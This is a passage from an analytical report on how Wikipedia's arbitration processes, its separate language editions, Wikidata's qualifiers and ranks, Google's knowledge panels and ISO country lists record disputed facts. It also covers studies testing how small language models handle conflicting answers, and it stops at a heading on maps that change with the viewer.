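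English Wikipedia also has an Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers that handles the worst disputes. It rules on how editors behave and leaves article content to the editors, so it would not decide whether an article should be called "Gaza genocide". Since 2008 it has built up restrictions for the whole Israeli-Palestinian topic area. Editors need an account at least 30 days old with 500 edits, get one revert a day instead of three, and can be banned from the topic.

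Past cases show why the committee looks at conduct. In 2008 the pro-Palestinian site The Electronic Intifada published leaked emails from an apparent influence campaign by CAMERA, a pro-Israel media watchdog. The plan was for supporters to feign interest in other subjects until they became administrators, then use their powers against pro-Palestinian editors. At least five editors received lifetime bans. In early 2024 the committee banned three people over another pro-Israel campaign, and that December it banned two pro-Palestinian editors for canvassing and restricted three more.

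In January 2025 the committee barred eight editors from the topic, six of them generally described as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israel. It based the bans on conduct, not opinions. It also created a "balanced editing restriction", which limits an editor to making no more than a third of their edits on the conflict. Rulings on conduct can still affect content. If the result of a dispute depends partly on how many people take part, removing six from one side and two from the other may change it. Bans also leave the banned editors' past work in place, which the Anti-Defamation League complained about in 2026.

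### What decides the outcome

Wikipedia's official position is that sources decide, and the Kyiv case is the best evidence that they do. Determined people with a sympathetic cause failed for years, then succeeded once English-language publishers had changed their usage. Editors settled the Gdańsk dispute by voting, but they mostly chose the names that English-language historians already used, which may be one reason the result lasted.

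Persistence mattered in both cases. Somebody had to file the thirteenth request for Kyiv after twelve had failed, and the Gdańsk vote came after years of reverts. But persistence seems to work mainly by keeping a question open until something else settles it.

Procedural skill is harder to measure. Hi-story Lessons summarises research on English Wikipedia's coverage of the Russia-Ukraine war, in which editors sympathetic to Russia repeatedly cited the rules on neutrality and verifiability to argue for disclaimers on negative reports about the Russian army. The same editors pressed to include a report of sexual violence by Ukrainian soldiers. Wikipedians call this use of the rules wiki-lawyering. The 500-edit requirement keeps out casual vandals and throwaway accounts, but it also favours veterans over newcomers who may know the subject better. A patient manipulator can meet it, and the people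 in the CAMERA emails planned to wait much longer than 30 days.

Sources probably limit which outcomes can last, and editors' numbers, stamina and skill matter most where the sources are split. The two naming disputes may overstate how much sources matter elsewhere, because anyone can count how many newspapers print "Kyiv". Editors deciding whether a killing was a massacre also have to judge which sources are qualified to say so.

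### From reverts to test questions

Researchers have also used old edit wars to test language models. For *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) wanted questions to which a model had probably read conflicting answers in training. They searched articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues for immediately reverted edits that had replaced a single word. To filter out vandalism and rephrasing, they dropped edits by anonymous users and edits that replaced a word with a near-synonym.

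A language model then wrote a question for each pair, with the two words as rival answers, and human annotators checked the results, leaving 694 questions. The annotators' agreement was fairly low (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so they had trouble telling a real dispute from a mistake even though they could look things up.

The researchers tested small versions of three models, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2. Each model answered a question from memory, then again with a passage that supported a particular answer. For comparison, the researchers also asked about stable facts, sometimes altering the passage to name a different answer. Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer in 78% of the stable cases but only 64% of the disputed ones. The figures were 71% and 63% for Mistral, and 61% and 60% for Qwen2.

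Marjanović and colleagues also sampled ten answers with the passage and ten without, grouped those that meant the same thing, and measured how far the passage had shifted the overall distribution. In all three models, the shift was smallest on disputed questions. This is surprising, because one might expect a model trained on two answers to be easier to sway than a model trained on only one. The researchers argue that competing answers from training make it harder for a new passage to prevail. They could not inspect the training data, however, so they used the number of reverts to estimate how much conflict it contained.

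These models had about seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards, and the researchers expected weaker effects in larger models. The questions also cover a narrow kind of dispute. Annotators discarded pairs that were just two spellings of a word, so a revert from "Kyiv" to "Kiev" would not have qualified. The questions leave out disputes over how much space to give each view, because those can't be reduced to a one-word swap.

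Li, Luo and colleagues' retrieval experiments, published a few months later, fill part of that gap because they used whole passages about disputed territories and included a stronger model. The passages changed the answers a great deal, so the resistance found in the three small models may not carry over to stronger models given fuller documents.

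## Why language editions describe the same subject differently

The 2005 vote on whether to call a city Gdańsk or Danzig applied only to English Wikipedia. German and Polish Wikipedia editors could choose for themselves. Each edition's editors also write most articles from scratch rather than translating a common original, so readers who look up the same subject in different languages can find different accounts. Developers train multilingual models on these differing accounts.

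### Where the differences come from

The editions have largely separate communities of editors. In one month's edits to the 46 largest editions, only about 15% of active editors worked in more than one language. Some editions also had to recruit hard to form a community, so their coverage depends heavily on who agreed to contribute. Zuckerman, who moderated sessions at Wikipedia's annual conference, recalls hearing how Ndesanjo, one of the people behind the Swahili edition, pressed bloggers into writing articles and persuaded Swahili teachers in the United States to assign them as classwork.

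Editors also read different sources. Johnson and colleagues point out that some communities have plenty of freely available news and research in their own language, while others have very little. Editors can therefore all follow the neutrality policy and still write different articles. For example, editors who rely on the local press in the invented Northern Front's home country might find that eight sources in ten call it terrorist, and would open their article with that word instead of "militant".

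Neutrality rules also vary between editions. Johnson and colleagues identified 126 neutrality policies by looking for pages with titles comparable to the English one, a method that doesn't show whether the policies are enforced. In 2011, the Polish page's section on avoiding "Polonocentrizm" included an instruction to write "Polish" instead of "our", and an admission that the best remedy would be to recruit foreigners and Polish emigrants. Each edition's own administrators enforce its rules, and in a small edition a handful of people can end up deciding who can edit.

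Governments affect who can edit Wikipedia. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) notes that China and Turkey have repeatedly blocked the site. A block leaves more of the writing to people abroad. Emigrants can influence an edition even without a block. Much of the editing on Persian Wikipedia has come from outside Iran, although most native speakers live in Iran.

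### How little the editions overlap

Hecht and Gergle (2010), in *The Tower of Babel Meets Web 2.0*, tested whether Wikipedia's language editions cover roughly the same subjects in roughly the same way, as many people who build software on Wikipedia assume. They compared 25 of the largest editions as of mid-2009, which had 11 million articles between them, and used the links between articles on the same subject in different languages to group the articles into concepts. More than 74% of the concepts had an article in only one language, and just 6,966, or 0.12%, had one in all 25. Some links were missing, but even on the least favourable assumption about them, 68% of concepts were in only one language. English Wikipedia was three times the size of the German edition but covered only about half of its concepts.

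Hecht and Gergle then compared articles on the same concept by what they linked to. For articles A and B, they divided the number of linked concepts in common by the number in whichever article had fewer:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

If a Spanish article links to 100 concepts, its German counterpart links to 60, and they have 24 in common, the overlap is 24/60, or 0.4. The average across 217,000 pairs was 0.41. Some of the differences came from linking habits. The Spanish and German articles on psychology both discussed biology, but only the Spanish one linked to it. Other differences were in content, such as a section on Latin America's contribution to psychology that appeared only in Spanish.

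These gaps also affected software. Hecht and Gergle ran a program that scores how closely two concepts are related, giving it articles from one language at a time. The scores correlated only weakly between languages, at 0.13 on average. The English version rated Thessaloniki and Iraq as more closely related than the German version did, because the English article on triumphal arches mentioned an arch in each place and the German article mentioned only the one in Thessaloniki. The editions are much larger now than in 2009 and editors have translation tools, so the exact figures are out of date.

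### The same person in two languages

Callahan and Herring (2011), in *Cultural Bias in Wikipedia Content on Famous Persons*, compared the English and Polish articles on 15 Americans and 15 Poles, from Muhammad Ali to Pope John Paul II. They collected the articles in 2008. The average lengths, in words, were:

| Subjects | English article | Polish article |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 8,249 | 958 |
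| Poles | 3,452 | 4,330 |

Every English article about an American mentioned some controversy. The Polish articles about Americans mostly mentioned little or none, and 93% of them were wholly or mostly positive, perhaps partly because they were so short. The English articles about Poles also covered controversies more fully than the Polish ones did. The Polish articles were therefore milder about both groups, so Polish editors protecting their compatriots can't be the whole explanation. The sample of 30 hand-picked people was too small for statistical tests.

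Samir, Park and colleagues automated this kind of comparison in *Locating Information Gaps and Narrative Inconsistencies Across Languages* (2024), using a method called InfoGap. A language model splits each article into single facts. For each fact, software finds the two facts closest in meaning in the other language's article, and a model judges whether either conveys the same information. These judgments scored between 0.78 and 0.90 against human ones, where 1 is perfect. The researchers applied the method to 2,700 biographies in English, French and Russian, half of them about LGBT people and half about similar people who were not.

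In the median biography, only 35% of the facts in English Wikipedia also appeared in the French edition, and 23% in the Russian. In the other direction, 55% of the French facts and 66% of the Russian ones appeared in English, but these shares fell to 29% for biographies of French people and 44% for biographies of Russian people. English Wikipedia therefore left out a larger share of the facts about the people whom local editors knew best.

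Samir and colleagues also conclude that Russian biographies of LGBT people disproportionately highlight negative facts. They estimate that 51% of the negative facts in those biographies also appear in English, against 39% for other people. This evidence is indirect, because it measures how much negative material the two editions share, not how much a Russian reader sees. Their model classed 1.4% of the Russian material as negative, compared with 7.7% of the English. An earlier study, *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020), offers better support. It found that Russian articles about LGBT people were more negative than Russian articles about comparable people, which was not true of English articles. The Russian article on the novelist Hugh Walpole, for example, left out many of his career accomplishments and two biographies that portray him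 favourably.

The French article on Chelsea Manning, who leaked secret American military documents, included an April 2013 statement by Ron Paul, a libertarian Republican, that Manning had done more for peace than President Obama. The English article left this out, although it was longer. Samir and colleagues suggest that hostile American opinion about the leaks may have contributed to the omission. English editors might also have put the statement in a separate article, which comparing only these two pages would not reveal. Even if every sentence in both articles is accurate, they could leave readers with different impressions of her.

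The Russian article on Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, described how he had asked staff to donate to Ukraine in 2022 and suspended sales in Russia. The English article included neither fact. The Kremlin is unlikely to have wanted these details included, so an edition in a country's language need not follow that country's government line.

### Framing and contradiction

More recent work covers many more languages at once. Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, took the opening sections of articles on 150 concepts in 20 editions. Software converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Chen measured the distance between the lists. Such software handles some pairs of languages worse than others. Even for neutral subjects such as chemical elements and colours, the average distance was 0.107 between Persian and Indonesian and 0.389 between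 Hindi and Chinese. Chen therefore subtracted that baseline:

calibrated distance = raw distance − average distance for neutral concepts in the same two languages

If the articles on temples are 0.40 apart in Hindi and Chinese and 0.20 apart in Persian and Indonesian, subtracting each pair's baseline leaves distances of 0.011 and 0.093. The Persian and Indonesian articles, which looked closer, are therefore further apart relative to their baseline.

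Religious concepts diverged most, at 0.034 above the baseline, and science and technology least, at 0.024 below it. Politics as a whole was close to the baseline, but editions described "democracy" and "human rights" similarly, and "censorship" and "refugee" quite differently. Religion also ranked first and science last with two other programs, but religion was clearly above the baseline with only one of the three, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

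Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, looked for contradictions, which a distance between two articles can't show. They matched tables from different editions and sorted the mismatches into categories. Tables suit this because a cell usually holds a single value. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) presents CLAIRE, a tool that flags conflicting statements for people as they browse, but its dataset covers only conflicts within English Wikipedia. Researchers still know much more about what editions leave out than about how often they contradict each other.

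Filling the gaps automatically would also be risky. *WikiGap* (2025) describes a tool that shows readers of English Wikipedia information found only in the French, Russian or Chinese edition. One example, from the French article, is that Peking duck became a favourite of Empress Cixi in the eighteenth century. Cixi was born in 1835, so the century is wrong, and an editor who copied the claim into the English edition would spread the mistake.

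### How a small group took over Croatian Wikipedia

From about 2011 to 2020, a group of nationalist administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia. They blocked editors who disagreed with them and ran fake accounts to make their policies look popular, according to a University of Washington summary quoted in The Signpost. Their articles repeated the Croatian far right's version of history. The article on Jasenovac, where Croatia's fascist Ustasha regime murdered tens of thousands of Serbs, Jews and Roma, called it a collection camp.

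On a healthy edition, other administrators can reverse a bad block, and editors can refuse to re-elect or reappoint whoever imposed it. Those checks stop working once one group holds the key posts and can remove the people who would vote against it.

In June 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment by an anonymous outside expert. It found that the group apparently "consisted of real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", as quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. The expert called the affair "project capture" and blamed it partly on the unusual division into Bosnian, Croatian, Serbian and Serbo-Croatian editions. Linguists often treat Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian as standard forms of one language, so a Serb or Bosnian could have read and challenged the Jasenovac article, but had another edition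 to go to.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Serbian Wikipedia was of similar size and age and faced similar pressure, but largely escaped capture. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares the two through interviews with 15 people. It proposes that Croatian Wikipedia was a valuable target, that its early administrators were slow to let others into positions of power, and that its editors relied on personal ties more than formal procedures. With only one captured edition to study, it is hard to tell which mattered most.

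Outsiders eventually ended the group's control. In November 2020 a discussion among Wikimedia editors led to a ban on the leading administrator, Kubura, from every Wikimedia project, though The Record credited the ban to the Foundation. Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, quotes a participant who said Kubura had an "army of socks", meaning fake accounts. Kharazian, Hill and Starbird, in *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture*, write that the edition is now largely fixed. By then Croatian readers had been getting a far-right account of the war from Wikipedia for most of a decade.

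### Ruwiki, a copy under Russian law

In June 2023, Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, the local organisation of Wikipedia supporters, launched Ruwiki in Russia. He copied its articles from Russian Wikipedia, and some were then changed to comply with Russian law, while the originals stayed the same.

Trokhymovych and colleagues compared 1.9 million articles on Russian Wikipedia and Ruwiki, using data from May to September 2023. Ruwiki's editors had changed only 1.75% of the articles, but those articles drew 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. Among articles linked to both Russia and Ukraine, Ruwiki's editors had changed 77.5%. They also did more of their editing during office hours than Russian Wikipedia's editors did. This may mean that many were paid, although Russian Wikipedia's volunteers may live in more time zones.

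About 44% of the changes concerned the war in Ukraine: which country a place belongs to, what to call the invasion, and how to describe sanctions. A language model sorted the changes, so the share is approximate. In articles about villages in eastern Ukraine, Ruwiki's editors replaced "Donetsk Oblast", the Ukrainian region, with "Donetsk People's Republic", Russia's name for the territory. They removed the category "Temporarily occupied territories of Ukraine" from 920 articles and added "Villages of the Donetsk People's Republic" to 621.

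A suspicious reader can compare a Ruwiki article with the original to see what its editors altered, but Croatian readers had no untouched copy to check against. Software doesn't check for such alterations unless a developer builds that in, and Medeyko has announced plans to use Ruwiki's text to train language models. The study covers only the site's first months and excludes articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch, so it probably misses some of their later changes.

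### Bias or local knowledge

Hecht and Gergle argue that many differences between editions don't need fixing. Only German Wikipedia had an article on Prinzipalmarkt, a shopping street in Münster. Danish readers would gain little from a section on Latin American psychologists. Local editors also know things outsiders don't, as InfoGap's figures for French and Russian subjects suggest. If every edition had to match the English one, much of that knowledge would disappear.

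But the administrators of Croatian Wikipedia could also have called their articles "local knowledge". One way to tell local knowledge from distortion is to ask whether an addition from another edition would correct the article or only lengthen it. An addition would only lengthen the Prinzipalmarkt article, but it would correct the Jasenovac article, because anyone who learned what happened there would have to revise what they had read.

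An edition's coverage is harder to judge when the subject's status is disputed. An edition whose local sources nearly all support one claimant may reasonably give that claim more space. It becomes misleading when it states the local claim as fact or leaves readers unable to learn that another claim exists. By that standard, Ruwiki's editors did more than shift emphasis when they deleted the category for occupied territories. A lopsided article may just reflect lopsided sources if editors who bring good sources for the other side can stay and argue, but readers have much less reason to trust it if administrators block those editors.

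### A common standard for neutrality

The Foundation's working group is exploring a common neutrality standard that would serve as a baseline for all the editions. An editor who found something like the Jasenovac article could then cite a standard that local administrators had not written. Small communities without a neutrality policy would also not have to draft their own.

The main objection to a standard modelled on English Wikipedia is that it could limit the independence of other editions, some of which have rules for local problems, such as the Polish warning about "our". The standard could also be hard to meet in languages with few newspapers or scholarly journals, and might push editors towards foreign sources.

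Heather Ford of the University of Technology Sydney objects that the Foundation's guidelines for researchers treat Wikipedia's definition of neutrality as the only valid one and neglect politics, culture and state influence. Her criticism is of the guidelines, but a common standard for more than 300 editions could have the same faults.

A shared text would also have little effect unless somebody enforced it. Croatian Wikipedia's administrators were already violating Wikipedia's basic principles on neutrality and verifiability, and only a ban from outside stopped their leader. If the Foundation or a global panel had the power to intervene sooner, it could rescue a captured edition, but it would also be deciding from a distance when a community's account of its own history had gone too far.

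## How knowledge graphs and official name lists record a disputed fact

Each language edition of Wikipedia can publish its own account of a disputed subject. Wikidata, a sister site that volunteers have been building since 2012, serves all the editions, so its editors have to fit rival accounts into a single entry. It is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as short statements, each linking a subject, a property and a value. Search engines and voice assistants also use it, and AI researchers train and test models with it.

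### What a statement leaves out

Heather Ford, the critic of Wikipedia's neutrality guidelines, and Mark Graham of the Oxford Internet Institute describe in *Provenance, Power and Place* (2016) how a 2,000-word document about a city becomes a set of short entries in such databases. For Johannesburg, these include "country: South Africa" and "inception: 1886".

Software handles entries like these far more easily than it handles prose. Graham's Slate article *Why Does Google Say Jerusalem Is the Capital of Israel?* (2015) gives the example of a new population figure for Nairobi. Someone enters it once in Wikidata, and it can then appear in many language editions of Wikipedia without separate edits.

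Suppose an encyclopedia contains this paragraph: "Israel calls Jerusalem its capital. Palestinians claim the eastern part, which Israel captured in 1967, as the capital of their own state. Most governments keep their embassies to Israel in Tel Aviv." A knowledge graph might reduce this to the statement "Jerusalem – capital of – Israel", which leaves out who makes the claim, who rejects it and which part of the city is disputed. Adding "Jerusalem – capital of – Palestine" restores the rival claim, but a reader who saw only the two statements might think the states had agreed to share the city.

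Whoever designs a database limits what anyone can record in it. Ford and Graham mention designs that accept distances only in miles, or population figures only from national statistics offices. If a design allowed only one country for each town, an editor could not record a second country's claim to it.

Editors also have to agree on what counts as one subject. Wikipedia's language editions differ in how they divide their coverage of Tibet (the historical region) and the Tibet Autonomous Region (the Chinese administrative unit). *Wikidata as Semantic Infrastructure* points out that Wikidata's editors have to connect these articles in one database.

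### Jerusalem, "Capital of Israel"

In 2012 Google began showing boxes of facts beside its search results. The facts came from its Knowledge Graph, which it built from Wikipedia, the CIA World Factbook, a user-edited database called Freebase and other sources. To see what happens to information about a contested place as it passes from such sources to Google, Ford and Graham compared how Jerusalem appeared in the Arabic, Hebrew and English Wikipedias, Wikidata, Freebase and Google. A translator helped with the Arabic and Hebrew, according to Graham (2016), in *Semantic Cities*.

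Google's box was titled "Jerusalem", with "Capital of Israel" underneath. Graham reported in Slate that people searching from Britain, the United States, Israel and the Palestinian territories were all likely to see this. At the time, no country except Israel recognised the city as Israel's capital, as Ford noted in a post for the Oxford Internet Institute. (The United States did so in December 2017.) Graham thought somebody at Google might have made a political choice, but that the wording much more likely came from the databases and the software that combined them. He couldn't check, because Google would not explain how it arrived at its results.

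Other searches Graham ran from London suggest that nobody was applying a consistent policy. Google listed Northern Cyprus as a state, although only Turkey recognised it, and Kosovo as a territory, although 112 countries recognised it. It described Abu Musa as an Iranian island in the Persian Gulf, without mentioning the United Arab Emirates' claim to it. A search for "Londonderry" produced "Derry".

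Ford and Graham concluded that moving facts from an encyclopedia into linked databases removed nuance, made sources harder to trace, and gave people less power to dispute the facts. They also concluded that nobody could see how their own version differed from other people's, because Google tailored results to each user.

### Why lost sources matter

Ford and Graham link the missing sources to a loss of power for users, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, who judged development programmes by what they enabled people to do. Someone who doubts a sentence on Wikipedia can check its source, tag it or rewrite it, but can do very little once Google has copied the fact into a box. In 2016 users could report an entry as wrong, but they got no reply and couldn't find out where the entry came from. For example, Google's population figure for Oxford didn't match the Wikipedia article linked beneath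 it. Ford and Graham guessed that Google had taken the figure from an older version of the article.

Wikidata gave people more ways to dispute a fact than Google did, since anyone can edit it, but its sourcing was poor. In 2016, about half of its statements had no reference, and another 30% credited Wikipedia without naming an article. Objectors also needed technical skill and had to persuade editors from every language in one place.

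*Jerusalem as anomaly* recounts how the writer Jillian York (2014) noticed in 2013 that Google's box for the time in Ramallah, a Palestinian city, placed it in Israel. York told a friend at Google, a contact most residents of Ramallah don't have, and the company fixed the error within a week.

Ford and Graham compared what each site allowed people to do, but didn't measure how often anyone succeeded in correcting a fact. Wikipedia is also less open than their comparison suggests, because restrictions on the Israeli-Palestinian topic area now stop newcomers from editing the article on Jerusalem. A database can also show its sources. Tim Berners-Lee and two colleagues, who proposed a web of machine-readable facts in 2001, wanted programs to supply evidence for a fact on request.

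### How Wikidata records a disagreement

Wikidata's designers expected disputes and gave editors four tools for them:

- Several values. An editor can enter both Ukraine and Russia as a town's country.
- References, which name the source for each value.
- Qualifiers, which add details to a single statement, such as a start date. One qualifier, "statement disputed by", names whoever rejects the statement.
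- Ranks. Every statement starts as "normal". Editors can mark it "preferred" if it is the most current or best reflects consensus, or "deprecated" if it is an error or was never true.

A qualifier belongs to a particular statement, so readers can tell which claim is disputed. GPTKB, a knowledge base that researchers extracted from a language model, is less precise. Its entry on Jerusalem gives Israel as the country and lists the State of Palestine under "disputedBy". That label applies to Jerusalem as a whole, so readers can't tell whether Palestine disputes the city's country, its borders or its status as a capital.

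The software researcher Dirk Riehle (2013) objected to Wikidata's approach, arguing that nobody can reduce a world-view to several values of one property. Daniel Kinzler, who worked on Wikidata, replied that multiple values handle different world-views well. Multiple values work for recording which country a town belongs to, but less well for Tibet, where people disagree about what the entry should cover, and for any event that each side recounts differently. For such cases, *A Conceptual Model for Attributions in Event-Centric Knowledge Graphs* (2025) proposes storing facts as valid only within a stated viewpoint, so that a program could retrieve one side's whole account without mixing it with the other's.

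### Querying the country of a Crimean town

Wikidata's tools only help if people who use the data retrieve what editors have recorded. Take an invented Crimean town called Alvera, with three statements about its country, all of normal rank:

| Country | Qualifiers |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | end time: 1991 |
| Ukraine | start time: 1991; statement disputed by: Russia |
| Russia | start time: 2014; statement disputed by: Ukraine |

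A programmer who wants the town's country would probably write the shortest query that works. In Wikidata's query language, with the town's name in place of its code number, it looks like this (P17 is the code for "country"):

```
SELECT ?country WHERE { wd:Alvera wdt:P17 ?country }
```

The prefix "wdt" tells the software to use a set of shortcuts that link a subject directly to a value. As Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues (2024), in *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records*, explain, the software creates these shortcuts automatically, and only for the highest-ranked statements about a property. It never creates one for a deprecated statement. The results therefore depend on the ranks:

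| Ranks | Result of the query |
|---|---|
| All three normal | Soviet Union, Ukraine, Russia |
| Ukraine and Russia preferred | Ukraine, Russia |
| Only Ukraine preferred | Ukraine |
| Only Russia preferred | Russia |

If all the values have equal rank, the programmer gets three countries without dates, including the Soviet Union, which no longer exists. Editors have a good reason to mark current values as preferred, because that removes the Soviet Union from the results. But if they mark only one of the two current claimants as preferred, the other is left out too. The programmer then gets one of the bare, one-sided answers about Crimea, even though the editors recorded both claims.

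None of these results includes "statement disputed by", because the shortcuts leave out qualifiers. To get it, the programmer has to go through the full statements:

```
SELECT ?country ?disputer WHERE {
  wd:Alvera p:P17 ?s .
  ?s ps:P17 ?country .
  OPTIONAL { ?s pq:P1310 ?disputer }
}
```

The second line finds each statement about the town's country, the third gets its value, and the fourth adds whoever disputes it, if an editor has named anyone. The results list Ukraine as disputed by Russia, and Russia as disputed by Ukraine. The query also returns statements of every rank, so the programmer would have to filter out any deprecated ones. This is easy for a programmer who knows the qualifier exists, but one who doesn't would have no reason to look for it, because the short query runs without an error.

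The same thing happens with real entries. Wikidata's editors recorded that a painting by Giacomo Balla is "possibly" part of a triptych, but the short query returns the triptych without the "possibly". For *Madonna with the Blue Diadem*, they kept an old attribution to Raphael at normal rank and marked Gianfrancesco Penni as preferred, so the short query returns only Penni. This is reasonable for an attribution scholars have abandoned, but the query would also omit Ukraine or Russia if editors marked the other as preferred.

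Under Wikidata's guidance, community consensus ultimately determines a disputed property's value, and editors can add other points of view as further values. The guidance leaves open whose agreement counts, which is the question Jimmy Wales and his critics argued over. If editors ranked the values for Crimea's country by UN votes, Ukraine would be preferred, whereas Russia would be preferred if they ranked them by who runs the local police. Marking either value as deprecated would treat a government's claim as a mistake in the data.

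### How much editors use these tools

Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, found that about 20% of Wikidata's 1.6 billion statements had qualifiers in January 2025. But very few of these qualifiers concern disputes. About 148 million of the 332 million qualified statements are authors' names, with a number as the qualifier to show each name's place in a list of authors.

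Few Wikidata editors seem to record disagreement. Minster and Zhitomirsky-Geffet looked for six signs of it in *Semi-automatic Assessment of Multiple Viewpoint Representation in Wikidata* (2026), including rival values, ranks, qualifiers that show ambiguity and properties that indicate a dispute. They also searched items' short descriptions for controversial terms and found them in fewer than 0.01%. Properties that explicitly mark a controversy were rare, and the items flagged as controversial mostly fell into a few categories. They call the results preliminary. The low percentages are also hard to interpret because many of Wikidata's more than 100 million items are things like stars and galaxies, which are not subject to disputes between governments.

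*Controversies in Wikidata*, by the Wikimedia Foundation researcher Diego (WMF) (2022), found that editors used "statement disputed by" for well-known controversies, but only with certain properties. More popular items also tended to attract more controversy, judging by signals such as reverts and discussion pages. The entry for an obscure village on a disputed border may therefore be one-sided because nobody has looked at it.

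To show that editors under-record disputes, a researcher needs an estimate of how many exist. Di Pasquale and colleagues found a way to make one for art. They counted claims with a "weaker logical status", meaning claims that are uncertain, disputed or out of date, and found that only 0.4% of visual artworks in Wikidata had a recorded debate over who made them, compared with 8.5% in the image database of RKD, a Dutch art history institute. Dutch art may have more doubtful attributions than art in general, but a twentyfold gap is hard to explain that way.

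The same study suggests that the tools confuse editors. Visual artworks had about 112,000 qualifiers expressing doubt, but all except about 4,000 were "circa", which only marks a date as approximate. Editors gave 588 different reasons for deprecating a statement, and could choose between near-duplicates such as "allegation" and "allegedly". Di Pasquale and colleagues also point out that a source for a fact is often easier to find than a source saying it is disputed. The study covers art and astronomy, so it offers only indirect evidence about territory.

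Wikidata's editors rarely argue openly. Koutsiana, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction*, sampled 567,220 items and found that reverts made up 0.05% of the changes. Only 0.02% of items had a discussion page, compared with 27% of Wikipedia articles. These low figures may not mean that editors agree, since other research they cite found that 95% of items had only ever had one editor. Edit wars help researchers find disputed articles on Wikipedia, but they are very rare on Wikidata.

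Koutsiana and colleagues studied the pages where editors discuss Wikidata as a whole. They found little hostility, but 62% of the controversial discussions closed without consensus. A quarter of the participants made useful points but didn't stay to reach an agreement. These arguments were mostly about procedure, such as whether to create or delete a property, so the 62% figure doesn't directly measure how often editors agree on the status of Crimea. Decisions about properties still affect such disputes indirectly, because editors can't record a distinction that no property or qualifier expresses.

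### Wikidata as an answer key

Wikidata is a free and very large source of answers for researchers who test what AI models know. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of models whose developers keep it secret, on the theory that a larger model can store more obscure facts. Li took the answers to 557 of the test's 1,400 questions from Wikidata. These were mostly the years in which universities, museums and sports clubs were founded, with some facts about places. Another model then marked each reply as correct, wrong or a refusal.

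An answer key with one value per question cannot record a dispute. Suppose a university dates its founding to 1450, when a monastery school opened on the site, and historians date it to 1810. If the key takes 1450 from Wikidata, a model that answers 1810 gets no credit, and whether a model that explains the disagreement gets credit depends on how lenient the marker is.

Li tried to remove ambiguous questions by testing six models of increasing ability. If a stronger model got a question wrong and a weaker one got it right, Li dropped the question, because this pattern suggests that the expected answer is open to dispute. This removed about 15% of the questions. The filter would remove the university question if the weaker model answered "1450" and the stronger one gave the historians' date, but would keep it if every capable model had learned the university's version.

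Dropping contested questions makes sense for estimating a model's size, which doesn't require every kind of fact. But a high score on such a test doesn't show that a model handles disputes well. Li's checks also found plain errors and ambiguities in the data. When Li drew a wider range of facts about obscure subjects from Wikidata, 33% to 46% of the candidates failed a comparison with other web sources.

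### Taiwan on the standard list of countries

Programmers who need a list of countries often use ISO 3166 rather than a knowledge graph. This standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives each country a name and a short code, such as FR for France. Taiwan's code is TW, and its name on the list is "Taiwan (Province of China)". Anyone who copies the list into a website's menu therefore labels Taiwan a province of China, which is Beijing's position, often without noticing.

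ISO says it takes its names from the United Nations, which has treated the People's Republic as China's only representative since 1971. Taiwan's government sued ISO in Switzerland in 2007 to have the name changed. It lost in 2010, when the Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruled that the civil courts could not decide the matter. ISO's defence is reasonable, because an engineering body has no expertise in sovereignty. But Taiwan has no vote in the UN, whose members are states, so following the UN always favours the governments that are already members.

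Programmers can use ISO's codes but take the names from another source. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for text on computers, publishes names for use in software, and its English list has just "Taiwan". An address form may therefore label Taiwan as a province or only by name, depending on which list the programmer downloaded.

Google has followed the UN in some cases but not others. In 2013 it changed "Palestinian territories" to "Palestine" on its local search page and other products, after the UN had upgraded Palestine to a non-member state (The Forward's *Israel Hits Back at Google Over ‘Palestine’ Search Engine Tag*). Israel's deputy foreign minister complained to Google's chief executive that the company was in effect recognising a Palestinian state. The foreign ministry's spokesman said Google had no authority to recognise states (Tablet's *As goes Google, so goes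 geopolitics?*). When Graham searched for Taipei in 2015, Google called it the capital of Taiwan, which the UN does not treat as a country.

### The Gulf of America

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the US government to rename the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". Officials changed the entry in the Geographic Names Information System, the federal register of place names. Google changed its maps three weeks after the order, explaining that it updates names when official government sources do. Wikipedia's editors waited for publishers to adopt the new name, as they had with "Kyiv", and in 2025 they kept the title "Gulf of Mexico" because most sources still used it.

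A company that follows an official register can apply the rule quickly and explain it easily, and its staff don't have to judge the merits of each change. But whoever controls the register can change the map by signing an order. The rule also works poorly for places that several countries share. Trump's order renaming the Gulf of Mexico applied only to the part over the US continental shelf, up to the maritime boundaries with Mexico and Cuba, but Google put the new name on the whole gulf for American users. Mexico's government objected on those grounds and later sued.

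Google's older rule for bodies of water was to use the names that the adjoining countries use. It published the rule after an Iranian petition accused it of ignoring international standards, according to WNYC Studios' *The World According to Google Maps*. Applied to the gulf between the United States and Mexico, that rule would now produce more than one name, because the two countries officially use different ones. Google shows "Gulf of America" to people in the United States, "Gulf of Mexico" to people in Mexico, and "Gulf of Mexico (Gulf of America)" to people elsewhere.

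### Maps that change with the viewer

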